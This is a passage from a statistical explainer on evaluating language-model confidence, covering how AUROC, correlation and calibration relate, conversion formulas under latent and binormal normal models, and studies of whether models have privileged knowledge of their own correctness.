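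Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from a forecasting prompt and measured how far the model's stated probability moved. Spearman's correlation between this shift and the change in the written reasoning was 0.215. When they included a second experiment, which inserted misleading articles, the correlation between the shift in the forecast and the shift in a probe's output was 0.565. This is evidence that the probe tracks influences on a forecast better than the written reasoning does, but these correlations don't measure whether either one identifies correct forecasts.

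Some correlations are computed across datasets, with each dataset as one data point. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied phrases such as "I think" in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase and dataset, they measured how consistently repeated samples supported the sentences containing the phrase. They computed Pearson's correlation between this consistency and the model's accuracy on the dataset, then averaged over phrases. The results ranged from 0.07 for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 0.70 for Qwen3-0.6B. A high value means that a phrase goes with more consistent answers on easier datasets, but it doesn't show that the phrase separates correct from wrong answers within a dataset.

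Liu and Cohan also measured whether the phrases kept the same order of consistency across datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the average Spearman correlation between datasets was 0.88. It fell to 0.27 when they excluded unhedged sentences, so most of the agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

### Why a correlation does not measure calibration

Correlation coefficients don't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Rank coefficients use only the order of the confidences. Pearson's correlation uses their values, but it stays the same when all of them are halved or raised by the same amount.

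A perfectly calibrated model can have a low correlation between confidence and correctness. For such a model, the difference in mean confidence between correct and wrong answers is s²/(p(1 − p)), and the point-biserial correlation becomes

$$r_{pb} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The earlier calibrated model, with half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%, has an accuracy of 70%. Its confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between its confidence and correctness is only 0.44. The square of this correlation is the Brier score's resolution term divided by its uncertainty term. If a calibrated model always states the same confidence, the standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined.

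Lee's results show the same separation. Claude Fable 5 was the only model with a clearly positive correlation, but in the version without context its mean confidence was 27 percentage points below its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was within one point of its accuracy, and its correlation was close to zero. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated, because matching average accuracy is only a weak form of calibration.

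Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, point out that Spearman's rho does not measure how close two sets of confidences are to being equal. They trained models to make their verbalised confidence match their token probability, and measured both the correlation and the average gap between the two. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, the correlation barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.17, while the gap more than doubled, from 24 to 52 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.22 even though the gap widened from 40 to 44 points. Someone who saw only the correlations would conclude that training had little effect on Mistral and helped Llama.

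## What correlation does an AUROC imply if confidence and correctness are bivariate normal?

The implied correlation depends on the model's accuracy as well as its AUROC. At 50% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.80 implies a correlation of about 0.64 between confidence and a latent variable that determines whether an answer is right. The normality assumption applies to this latent variable rather than to correctness itself, which takes only the values 0 and 1. Two other well-known formulas also assume normality, but they give correlations of 0.81 and 0.51 for the same AUROC because they describe different pairs of variables.

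### The latent variable model

Suppose that some questions lie comfortably within a language model's ability, some lie at its edge and others lie beyond it. Let U be a hidden variable that measures how comfortably a question lies within that ability, and let the answer be correct when U is above a threshold Δ. If U has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the accuracy is

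$$p = P(U > \Delta) = 1 - \Phi(\Delta),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The threshold is 0 at 50% accuracy, −0.84 at 80%, −1.64 at 95% and −2.33 at 99%. A more accurate model has a lower threshold, so more questions clear it.

Let V be the language model's confidence in its answer, also on a standard normal scale. We assume that U and V are *bivariate normal* with correlation r, the latent correlation. This means that each is normal and, for any given V, U is normal with mean rV and variance 1 − r².

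Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, use this model to connect AUROC with correlation. Their examples are medical, with death within five years as the 0/1 outcome, but the mathematics is the same for correct and wrong answers. A *Gaussian copula* is a weaker assumption than normality of the raw scores, because it requires only that some increasing transformation of confidence be jointly normal with the hidden variable. Confidences from 0 to 1 can therefore fit the model even though they are not normal. The transformation does not change the AUROC, so converting an AUROC into r does not require finding it.

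Dey and Zipunnikov call r² the *latent R²*, the share of the variance in U that V accounts for. A latent correlation of 0.64 gives a latent R² of 0.41.

### Deriving the AUROC

Draw two answers at random, with hidden variables U and U′, confidences V and V′, and grades Y and Y′. Let S be the share of all such pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, where pairs with the same grade count as zero. As the previous section showed, S = 2p(1 − p)(2A − 1) for any distribution, so

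$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{S}{4p(1-p)}.$$

The normal model is needed only to find S. Write sgn(x) for the sign of x, which is 1 if x is positive and −1 if it is negative. A pair is in the right order when the difference in grades has the same sign as the difference in confidences, so

$$S = E\left[(Y - Y')\,\mathrm{sgn}(V - V')\right] = 2\,E\left[Y\,\mathrm{sgn}(V - V')\right].$$

The second step holds because swapping the two answers changes the sign of V − V′. This step simplifies the problem by removing the second answer's grade.

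Now let W = (V − V′)/√2. V and V′ are independent standard normal variables, so their difference has variance 2, and dividing by √2 makes W standard normal. U has correlation r with V and none with V′, so its correlation with W is r/√2. Y is 1 when U is above Δ and 0 otherwise, which gives

$$\frac{S}{2} = P(U > \Delta,\, W > 0) - P(U > \Delta,\, W < 0).$$

Let Φ₂(Δ, 0; r/√2) be the probability that U is at most Δ and W is at most 0, given their correlation of r/√2. W is negative half the time, so the second probability above is ½ − Φ₂. The two probabilities add up to p, so the first is p − ½ + Φ₂. Subtracting gives 2Φ₂ − (1 − p), and 1 − p is Φ(Δ). The AUROC is therefore

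$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2\,\Phi_2\!\left(\Delta, 0; \frac{r}{\sqrt 2}\right) - \Phi(\Delta)}{2p(1-p)}.$$

If r is 0, U and W are independent, Φ₂ is half of Φ(Δ), and the AUROC is 0.5.

At 50% accuracy, Δ is 0 and the formula becomes much simpler. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives a result that Stieltjes already knew in 1889: two standard normal variables with correlation ρ are both negative with probability ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). With ρ = r/√2, this gives

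$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r = \sqrt 2\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

For an AUROC of 0.80, r is √2 × sin(0.471), or 0.64.

Other accuracies require a numerical integral. Meyer also gives a formula that expresses Φ₂ through *Owen's T function*, which many statistics packages include. Substituting it gives

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{T\!\left(\Delta,\, r/\sqrt{2 - r^2}\right)}{p(1-p)}, \qquad T(h, a) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^a \frac{e^{-h^2(1+x^2)/2}}{1+x^2}\,dx.$$

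The table shows the resulting AUROCs.

| Latent correlation r | AUROC at 50% accuracy | AUROC at 80% | AUROC at 95% | AUROC at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.650 |
| 0.4 | 0.683 | 0.698 | 0.739 | 0.786 |
| 0.6 | 0.779 | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| 0.8 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.937 | 0.968 |

The AUROC always rises with r, so each combination of AUROC and accuracy corresponds to exactly one latent correlation. Accuracies of p and 1 − p give the same AUROC, so the 99% column also applies to a model that is right 1% of the time.

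At 80% accuracy, the latent correlation is almost equal to Somers' D, or 2A − 1. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a latent correlation of 0.40, and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.80. At 50% accuracy, the latent correlation and Somers' D can differ by about 0.04, although Dey and Zipunnikov describe them as almost identical there.

The ten-answer example has an AUROC of 0.6875 and an accuracy of 60%, which imply a latent correlation of 0.41. Ten answers with several ties are far too few to check the assumption of bivariate normality, so the example only illustrates the calculation.

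Dey and Zipunnikov define the AUROC as the larger of A and 1 − A, so it is never below 0.5. The formulas above keep the sign of the correlation, because a language model whose confidence is higher for wrong answers should have a negative correlation. Dey and Zipunnikov's formula for Spearman's rho uses an unusual definition with no correction for tied grades. At 50% accuracy, uninformative confidence would have a "rho" of 1.5 by that definition, so the formula doesn't work with values from standard software.

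One pair of estimates in their medical example also seems inconsistent. Among 3,069 older adults, 321 of whom died within five years, total physical activity had an AUROC of 0.75 and a latent R² of 0.33 without survey weights. With a death rate of about 10%, an AUROC of 0.75 implies a latent R² of 0.21. Their weighted estimates, an AUROC of 0.80 and a latent R² of 0.29, are much closer to the formula's values.

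### Dunlap's formula for two continuous variables

In 1994, the psychologist William Dunlap published a similar formula:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

It applies to two continuous variables, neither of which has a threshold, that are bivariate normal with correlation r. If the variables are height and weight, P is the probability that the taller of two random people is also the heavier one. This is the C index from the previous section.

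In *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, Gneiting and Walz (2021) consider three predictors whose correlations with a continuous outcome are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The C indices are 0.795, 0.667 and 0.564, as Dunlap's formula implies. Splitting the outcome into two classes at its median gives higher values, with AUROCs of 0.883, 0.730 and 0.590.

The AUROCs are higher because splitting the outcome removes many difficult comparisons. The C index includes pairs with nearly equal outcomes, which a predictor often puts in the wrong order. After the split, most of these pairs fall on the same side of the threshold and are no longer compared, so the remaining pairs have outcomes further apart on average.

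Dunlap's formula therefore overstates the correlation when applied to the AUROC of answer-correctness. For an AUROC of 0.80, it gives r = sin(0.3π), or 0.81, while the latent model gives 0.64 at 50% accuracy. Dunlap's formula is suitable for graded answers with no ties, such as summaries scored for quality on a fine scale, provided that confidence and quality are bivariate normal.

### The binormal model and Cohen's d

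Many published conversion tables rest on the *binormal model*, which assumes that confidence is normal among correct answers and also normal among wrong ones. In the equal-variance version, both groups have the same standard deviation. The gap between their means, measured in standard deviations, is **Cohen's d**:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean confidences of correct and wrong answers, and s_within is the standard deviation within each group.

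Put confidence on a scale where s_within is 1. The difference between the confidence of a random correct answer and that of a random wrong one is then normal with mean d and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt 2\,\Phi^{-1}(A).$$

An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to d = 1.19, whatever the accuracy.

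The point-biserial correlation follows from d and the accuracy. Over all answers, the variance of confidence is 1 within the groups plus p(1 − p)d² between them. Putting this into the formula for the point-biserial correlation gives

$$r_{pb} = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + p(1-p)\,d^2}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{1}{p(1-p)}}}.$$

With d = 1.19 and 50% accuracy, this is 1.19/√(1.42 + 4), or 0.51.

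*Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005) gives a table of equivalent values of AUROC, d and r for forensic psychologists comparing studies that used different measures. In *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, Salgado (2018) points out that the table assumes a base rate of 50%, and extends it to lower base rates. For an AUROC of 0.80, the point-biserial correlation is 0.511 at a base rate of 50%, 0.479 at 30%, 0.430 at 20% and 0.336 at 10%. The correlation depends on the base rate p only through p(1 − p), so the last three values also apply to accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. At 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80, the Rice and Harris table would overstate the correlation by about half.

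Salgado also warns against treating every two-valued variable in the same way. Some are naturally binary, such as whether a patient received a treatment. Others come from cutting a continuous variable in two, as when a teacher turns exam marks into passes and fails. In the second case, the point-biserial correlation understates the correlation with the original variable. If that variable is normal, the correction is

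$$r = r_{pb}\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\varphi(\Delta)},$$

where φ(Δ) is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold. The correction multiplies the correlation by 1.25 at 50% accuracy and by 3.73 at 99%.

Converting the point-biserial correlation of 0.511 to a latent correlation gives 0.64, which agrees with the latent model. The two values are compatible because the point-biserial correlation measures how closely confidence follows the 0/1 grade, while the latent correlation measures how closely confidence follows the hidden variable behind the grade.

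The next table compares the three conversions. Dunlap's column does not depend on accuracy because his formula has no threshold.

| AUROC | Dunlap's r | Latent r at 50% accuracy | Latent r at 80% | Latent r at 95% | Point-biserial at 50% accuracy | Point-biserial at 80% | Point-biserial at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
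| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

An AUROC of 0.80 can convert to a correlation anywhere from 0.25 to 0.81, depending on the formula and the accuracy, so a converted correlation is ambiguous unless the paper states both. For the ten-answer example, the three conversions give 0.56, 0.41 and 0.32. The actual point-biserial correlation was 0.37, so the binormal conversion is somewhat off even for the coefficient it is meant to estimate. Computing that coefficient directly is better when the individual confidences and grades are available.

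### The effect of accuracy at a fixed correlation

In the latent model, accuracy affects the AUROC and the point-biserial correlation in opposite ways. The table holds r at 0.4 and changes only the threshold.

| Accuracy | AUROC | Point-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.683 | 0.319 |
| 80% | 0.698 | 0.280 |
| 95% | 0.739 | 0.189 |
| 99% | 0.786 | 0.107 |

The AUROC rises with accuracy because wrong answers have lower values of the hidden variable on average. At 50% accuracy, the hidden variable averages 0.80 for correct answers and −0.80 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.60. At 99% accuracy, only the lowest 1% of answers are wrong, and the averages are 0.03 and −2.67, a gap of 2.69 before rounding. The gap in mean confidence is r times as large, so with r = 0.4 it grows from 0.64 to 1.08. This makes a random correct answer more likely to have higher confidence than a random wrong one.

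The point-biserial correlation multiplies the same difference by √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.50 to about 0.10. The correlation therefore falls even though the difference grows. When nearly all answers are correct, most of the variation in confidence is among correct answers and is unrelated to correctness.

Geneticists have long known about this effect. They often treat a disease as the result of a normally distributed *liability* that makes a person ill when it exceeds a threshold. Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, used this model to study how well genes could predict disease. They compared a disease that affects half the population with one that affects 1%, keeping the share of liability due to genes the same. When both diseases were highly heritable, a particular cut-off on genetic liability identified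 26% of people with the common disease, with almost no false positives. The same cut-off identified 99% of people with the rare disease, along with 12% of those without it. The rare disease is easier to predict because people must have an unusually high liability to get it.

AUROC and correlation can rank language models in opposite orders. Suppose one model is right half the time and its confidence has a latent correlation of 0.5 with correctness, while another is right 99% of the time and has a latent correlation of 0.4. The second model has the higher AUROC, 0.79 compared with 0.73, but its point-biserial correlation is only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the first. The second model's few errors are easier to pick out from its correct answers, even though the first model's confidence follows the hidden variable behind correctness more closely.

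Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.787 for Qwen3 on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 96%, and 0.859 on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was 73%. Under the bivariate normal model, these correspond to latent correlations of about 0.47 and 0.74. If the correctness threshold moved so that Qwen3 got half of each set right and the correlations stayed the same, the AUROCs would be about 0.71 and 0.85. Assuming that the latent model fits, Qwen3's high accuracy on GSM8K therefore adds about 0.07 to its AUROC there.

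Accuracy explains little of the trend Plaut and colleagues found, in which more accurate chat models had higher AUROCs. GPT-4 Turbo's average AUROC of 0.855, at 86.6% accuracy, implies a latent correlation of about 0.69. At 50% accuracy, the same correlation would give an AUROC of 0.82. Falcon 7B's AUROC was 0.518, so nearly all of the difference between the two models remains. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over several datasets, but the gap is too large for the difference in accuracy to explain.

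Below 50% accuracy, the effect reverses, and AUROC falls as accuracy rises with r fixed. If r stays at 0.4 while accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, the AUROC falls from 0.739 to 0.683. A language model that improves on a very hard test could therefore have a falling AUROC even though its confidence is as strongly correlated with the hidden variable as before.

r is unlikely to stay exactly the same when accuracy changes. Further training can change both a model's accuracy and how its confidence relates to correctness, and harder questions may differ from easy ones in more than their threshold. The calculation gives the change in AUROC that would result from moving only the threshold, with r fixed.

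### Testing the assumption

Gneiting and Walz's example lets us check the formula on data that do satisfy the assumption. They drew 400 cases from a bivariate normal distribution and counted the outcome as positive when it was at least 1, which happens about 16% of the time. For predictors with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the sample AUROCs were 0.91, 0.72 and 0.61. The formula gives 0.906, 0.755 and 0.602. The sample AUROC for the 0.5 correlation is 0.035 below the formula's value, which is unsurprising with only about 63 positive outcomes.

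Real confidences may not satisfy the assumption. Dey and Zipunnikov acknowledge this and say that researchers need methods to detect when data depart from the Gaussian copula.

The part of the assumption about confidence alone is easy to satisfy. Any confidence without ties can be made normal by replacing each value with the normal score for its rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the 90th percentile becomes 1.28. What could fail is the relation between confidence and accuracy. For a normal score v, the hidden variable has mean rv and variance 1 − r², so the probability of a correct answer is

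$$P(Y = 1 \mid V = v) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{rv - \Delta}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right).$$

A researcher can check the bivariate normal assumption by grouping answers by confidence and plotting Φ⁻¹ of each group's accuracy against the normal score of its confidence rank. Apart from sampling noise, the points should lie on a straight line with slope r/√(1 − r²). For an AUROC of 0.80 and 50% accuracy overall, the assumption implies 86% accuracy at the 90th percentile of confidence and 14% at the 10th.

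This pattern could break if a language model repeats certain misconceptions with full confidence. Its accuracy may then stop rising well before its confidence reaches its maximum, and the points would level off instead of following a line.

The AUROC alone can't reveal such a failure. Suppose a language model is always right on the 18% of answers with the highest confidence, always wrong on the 18% with the lowest, and right half the time on the remaining 64%, regardless of confidence. The accuracy is 50% and the AUROC is about 0.80, so the formula gives a latent correlation of 0.64. But no bivariate normal distribution produces these data, because accuracy would have to rise steadily with confidence through the middle range.

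Extreme cases can also distort the estimate. Dey and Zipunnikov simulated data in which up to 15% of cases paired a very high value of the hidden variable with a very low predictor value, or the reverse. In the hardest condition, which also had uneven sampling, the estimated AUROC was off by as much as 0.3. They propose a more robust estimate that uses only whether each predictor value is above or below the median, and its largest error was 0.12. With language models, however, a user may want to find very confident errors. A robust method reduces their influence to recover the AUROC of the remaining data, which could make the model look better than it is in use.

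### How far the binormal model departs from the latent model

The latent model and the binormal model can't both hold exactly on the same scale unless r is 0. If confidence is normal over all answers, splitting them at a threshold on U makes it skewed within each group. At 50% accuracy, confidence is skewed to the right among correct answers and to the left among wrong ones. The skewness is mild even for r = 0.8, at about 0.24 in magnitude, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. Conversely, if confidence is normal within each group but the means differ, it isn't normal over all answers.

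The two groups can also have different variances. With r = 0.8 and 99% accuracy, the variance of confidence is 0.96 among correct answers but only 0.42 among wrong ones. *Binormal model*, a chapter of an online textbook on medical imaging, gives a version of the formula for unequal variances. If wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and correct answers have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

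$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right).$$

Geneticists use this version to approximate the latent model. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* (So and Sham, 2010) calculates the mean and variance that thresholding produces in each group, then treats both groups as normal. Wray and colleagues do much the same, and note that the approximation gets worse as heritability rises, which corresponds to a higher r here.

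At 50% accuracy, the approximation is very good for moderate correlations. For r = 0.4 it gives an AUROC of 0.683, which matches the exact value to three decimals. For r = 0.8 it gives 0.880, where the exact value is 0.883, and for r = 0.95 it gives 0.950 instead of 0.969. At r = 1, confidence separates correct and wrong answers perfectly, so the exact AUROC is 1. The approximation gives only 0.969 because two overlapping normal distributions cannot have an AUROC of 1.

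The equal-variance tables are less accurate when errors are rare and discrimination is strong. For a latent correlation of r = 0.8 and 99% accuracy, the latent model gives an AUROC of 0.968 and a point-biserial correlation of 0.21, while converting that AUROC with the equal-variance formula gives 0.25. For r = 0.4 at the same accuracy, both methods give 0.11. For the middling AUROCs that many studies report, the choice of model therefore matters little compared with the choice between a point-biserial and a latent correlation.

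### Confidences that take only a few values

Both conversions assume that no two confidences are equal. Language models often state their confidence in round numbers, which produces ties and makes the conversions invalid. Dey and Zipunnikov list ties among the limitations of their method.

Suppose a model is right half the time and its confidence has a latent correlation of 0.64 with correctness. With continuous scores, the AUROC would be 0.80. If the model can only say "sure" or "unsure", and says each half the time, it says "sure" for 72% of the correct answers and 28% of the wrong ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.72. Putting 0.72 into the formula for continuous confidence gives a latent correlation of 0.48, although the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

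With a median split on both variables, Dunlap's formula gives the correct AUROC, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, even though he derived it for two continuous variables. This is a coincidence of the 50–50 splits and doesn't make his formula suitable for tied confidences in general.

The textbook chapter *Binormal model* works through a less extreme case. Two equal-variance groups lie two standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is 0.921. If an observer rates cases separately only above a high cut-off and gives all the others the same low rating, the AUROC falls to 0.824. The binormal formula would then give a d of 1.32 instead of 2. A language model that gives most of its answers the same confidence and distinguishes only among the rest would lose information in the same way.

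An extension of the latent model allows for heaping. *Sparse semiparametric canonical correlation analysis for data of mixed types* (2018) reviews the general method, which Fan and colleagues developed in 2017. A *bridge function* maps each latent correlation to the Kendall's tau it would produce, and inverting the function gives an estimate of r from the observed tau. The derivation above uses the bridge function for a continuous variable and a binary one.

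*Regression and Dimension Reduction for Multivariate Mixed-Type Data via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2022) extends the approach to *ordinal* variables, which have a few ordered levels. Each level covers an interval of the underlying normal variable, with cut-offs that depend on how often each level occurs. If a language model states 90% or less on a third of its answers, the cut-off between 90% and the next level up is −0.43, the point with a third of the normal distribution below it. The bridge function uses these cut-offs together with Δ, so it accounts for ties.

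The correction still assumes that a bivariate normal relationship underlies the stated confidence levels, and fewer levels give less evidence about whether it does. With only "sure" and "unsure", some latent correlation will fit any results exactly, so the data cannot be used to test the assumption.

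## Does a high AUROC show self-knowledge, or only that some questions are harder than others?

Either can produce a high AUROC, and the figure alone doesn't show which one did. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, gets 90 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It also answers 100 hard questions, gets 30 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.3. Within each set the confidence is constant, so the AUROC is 0.5 and confidence doesn't help find the errors. Pooling the sets gives 120 correct answers, 80 wrong ones and 9,600 pairs:

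- In 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, a correct answer from the easy set outranks a wrong answer from the hard set.
- In 90 × 10 + 30 × 70 = 3,000 pairs, both answers come from the same set and tie.
- In 30 × 10 = 300 pairs, a wrong answer from the easy set outranks a correct answer from the hard set.

The pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or about 0.81. Someone who had never seen the model's answers could get the same AUROC by sorting the questions into easy and hard.

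The pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% of the questions came from the easy set, the AUROC would be 0.70. If the two sets were equal in size but the model got 80% of the harder one right, with a constant confidence of 0.8, the AUROC would be 0.60. So AUROCs from tests with different mixes of questions aren't directly comparable. For example, the very high AUROC that Kadavath and colleagues found on arithmetic came from a set with a wide range of difficulty.

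Pooling can also hide a good signal. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to correct answers and 0.5 to wrong ones in the easy set, but 0.9 and 0.8 in the hard set. The AUROC is 1 within each set but 0.34 when the sets are pooled, because the wrong answers to hard questions outrank the correct answers to easy ones.

### Comparing questions of similar difficulty

The simplest remedy is to compute the AUROC within each set and average the results, which gives 0.5 in the original example. This only partly removes the problem, because a single set of trivia questions also contains easy and hard ones.

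A stricter test is to match questions on difficulty. A researcher can estimate each question's difficulty from the share of other models that answer it correctly, then compare correct and wrong answers only between questions of similar difficulty. An AUROC above 0.5 then reflects information that the other models' results don't contain. But matching also removes credit for recognising that a question is hard, which gives a model a reason to doubt its answer even if every other model would struggle too. A paper can report both the matched and unmatched AUROC, since they measure different things.

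The closest possible match is between two answers to the same question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, made this comparison with five open models and four sets of questions. They gave the model an answer and had it state only the probability that the answer was correct. Each answer was either the dataset's reference answer or a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

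The correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more confidence on average. It got more in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. If ties count as half, this is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.55. When the same models stated confidence in their own answers to different questions, the AUROC averaged 0.702. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pairs include only questions that at least one other model got wrong. Still, the gap suggests that much of the 0.702 comes from differences between questions.

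Stated confidence was low for absurd answers, averaging 18.3% when the answer was taken from the reference answer to an unrelated question. But among plausible answers, wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another raised confidence by 11.4 points.

These results are for answers supplied to the model. A model may have information about an answer it has just produced that it lacks about someone else's. Kim and Kang did find a small, unhelpful effect specific to the model. On questions it had got wrong, the model gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer.

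### The dispute over privileged access

*Privileged access* means that a model's confidence contains information about the model that an outside observer lacks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual test, in which an observer gets the same data about the model's behaviour and researchers check whether the model still predicts itself better. A high AUROC doesn't settle whether a model has privileged access, because the observer's AUROC might be equally high.

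In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to predict which MMLU questions they would each answer correctly, and which ones the other would. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own successes with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0%. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether either model's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, and conclude that models have little self-knowledge that helps them predict correctness.

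The comparison without answers is a weak test for an advantage, because neither model did much better than a predictor that always said "correct". Such a predictor would have scored about 66%, the share of questions Llama got right. Kadavath and colleagues found weak evidence of an advantage in a similar experiment where prediction worked much better, but Kapoor and colleagues' results with Mistral and LLaMA-2 agree with those of Xiao and colleagues.

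Xiao and colleagues then trained a *generalized correctness model*, a version of Qwen3 8B that learned from the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROCs on MMLU were as follows.

| Model whose answers are judged | The model's own P(True), untrained | Predictor trained on that model's answers | Generalized correctness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | not given | 0.849 |
| Qwen3 8B | not given | 0.835 | 0.867 |
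| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The training data included no answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3 32B, so the general model must have learned patterns that many models share. Knowing which model gave the answer seemed to matter little. In a version that was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Part of the general model's lead over the single-model predictors may come from having about eight times as much training data.

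These results show that an outside observer with thousands of graded answers can often judge a model better than the model's untrained P(True) does. They don't show that the model lacks the information, because P(True) may express it badly. How a signal is read can matter a lot. When Kim and Kang computed token probabilities for the same answers after two different prompts, the average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

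Probes avoid some of this difficulty by reading the activations directly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they had read a question but before they wrote anything. A linear probe trained on trivia predicted whether the answer would be right. It also worked on other sets of factual questions, where it outperformed the models' verbalised predictions and methods that didn't use the activations. It generalised poorly to the maths problems in GSM8K.

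The experiment shows that a model's activations contain more information about whether it will answer correctly than its words convey. That information may not be about the model itself, because the activations also represent the question's subject and wording, from which a probe could learn how hard the question is for models in general. A stronger control would be to train a probe on a second model's activations to predict the first model's successes. If that probe did as well as the original, the first model's activations would offer no privileged access to whether it will succeed.

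### A shared sense of difficulty

Moran and colleagues report the most sceptical result in *LLM Metacognition*, an undated article by the company Pareto about its own research. They took questions from SQuAD, a reading test, removed the passages that contain the answers, and asked 19 models whether they could answer the questions. Each model gave its reasoning and then said yes or no.

Moran and colleagues then estimated how similar the models' predictions were using the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes or no comes from applying a threshold to a normally distributed variable, much like the latent model of correctness in the previous section. A single factor explained 55% of the variance in the predictions. The researchers interpret this factor as a shared estimate of how hard each question is, to which each model applies its own cut-off for saying yes. They conclude that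 the models aren't assessing their own abilities.

A shared factor alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Models trained on similar text tend to get the same questions right, so their predictions would be strongly correlated even if each model perfectly predicted its own successes. The decisive test is whether a model's own predictions match its successes better than other models' predictions do. Moran and colleagues leave open whether anything beyond noise remains after removing the shared factor.

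They also found no clear relation between the models' average confidence and their average accuracy (slope 0.097, p = 0.5). This result concerns how readily each model says yes, which does not affect AUROC, so it is not evidence about how well any model separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

In a further test, they adjusted the activations of Mistral-7B along a single direction, which made it say yes more or less often. By choosing the size of the adjustment, they could match another model's answers about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, since two models that independently say yes to 80% of the questions would agree on 68% of them.

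The article isn't peer-reviewed and omits details needed to check the analysis. For instance, it dismisses a second factor, which explains 30% of the variance, because a similar factor appears in scrambled data. But it gives the size of the scrambled-data factor as roughly 25% in one place, and elsewhere reports that the scrambled data has a single dominant factor of about 2%. The article's hypothesis is plausible, and the evidence for it is suggestive.

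Other researchers have tried to remove difficulty statistically. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report, describes a game in which a model either answers a question or delegates it to a teammate. A model with useful self-knowledge should delegate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test. The highest correlation between a model's choices and its earlier correctness was 0.32, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66 if the model delegates as often as it was wrong. After the analysis controlled for surface cues such as question length, several models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong. But the report acknowledges that a model may use cues the analysis didn't include.

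Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, varied the difficulty of the questions by using invented cases with stronger or weaker evidence. GPT-4.1-nano had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in each case. The AUROC was 0.876, and confidence was still higher on correct answers after adjusting for the strength of the evidence. However, only seven of 108 answers were wrong. All seven were on cases of Alzheimer-type decline with moderate evidence that was conflicting or incomplete, and the adjustment didn't account for the diagnosis. The remaining difference in confidence may therefore reflect a kind of case that was hard for the model.

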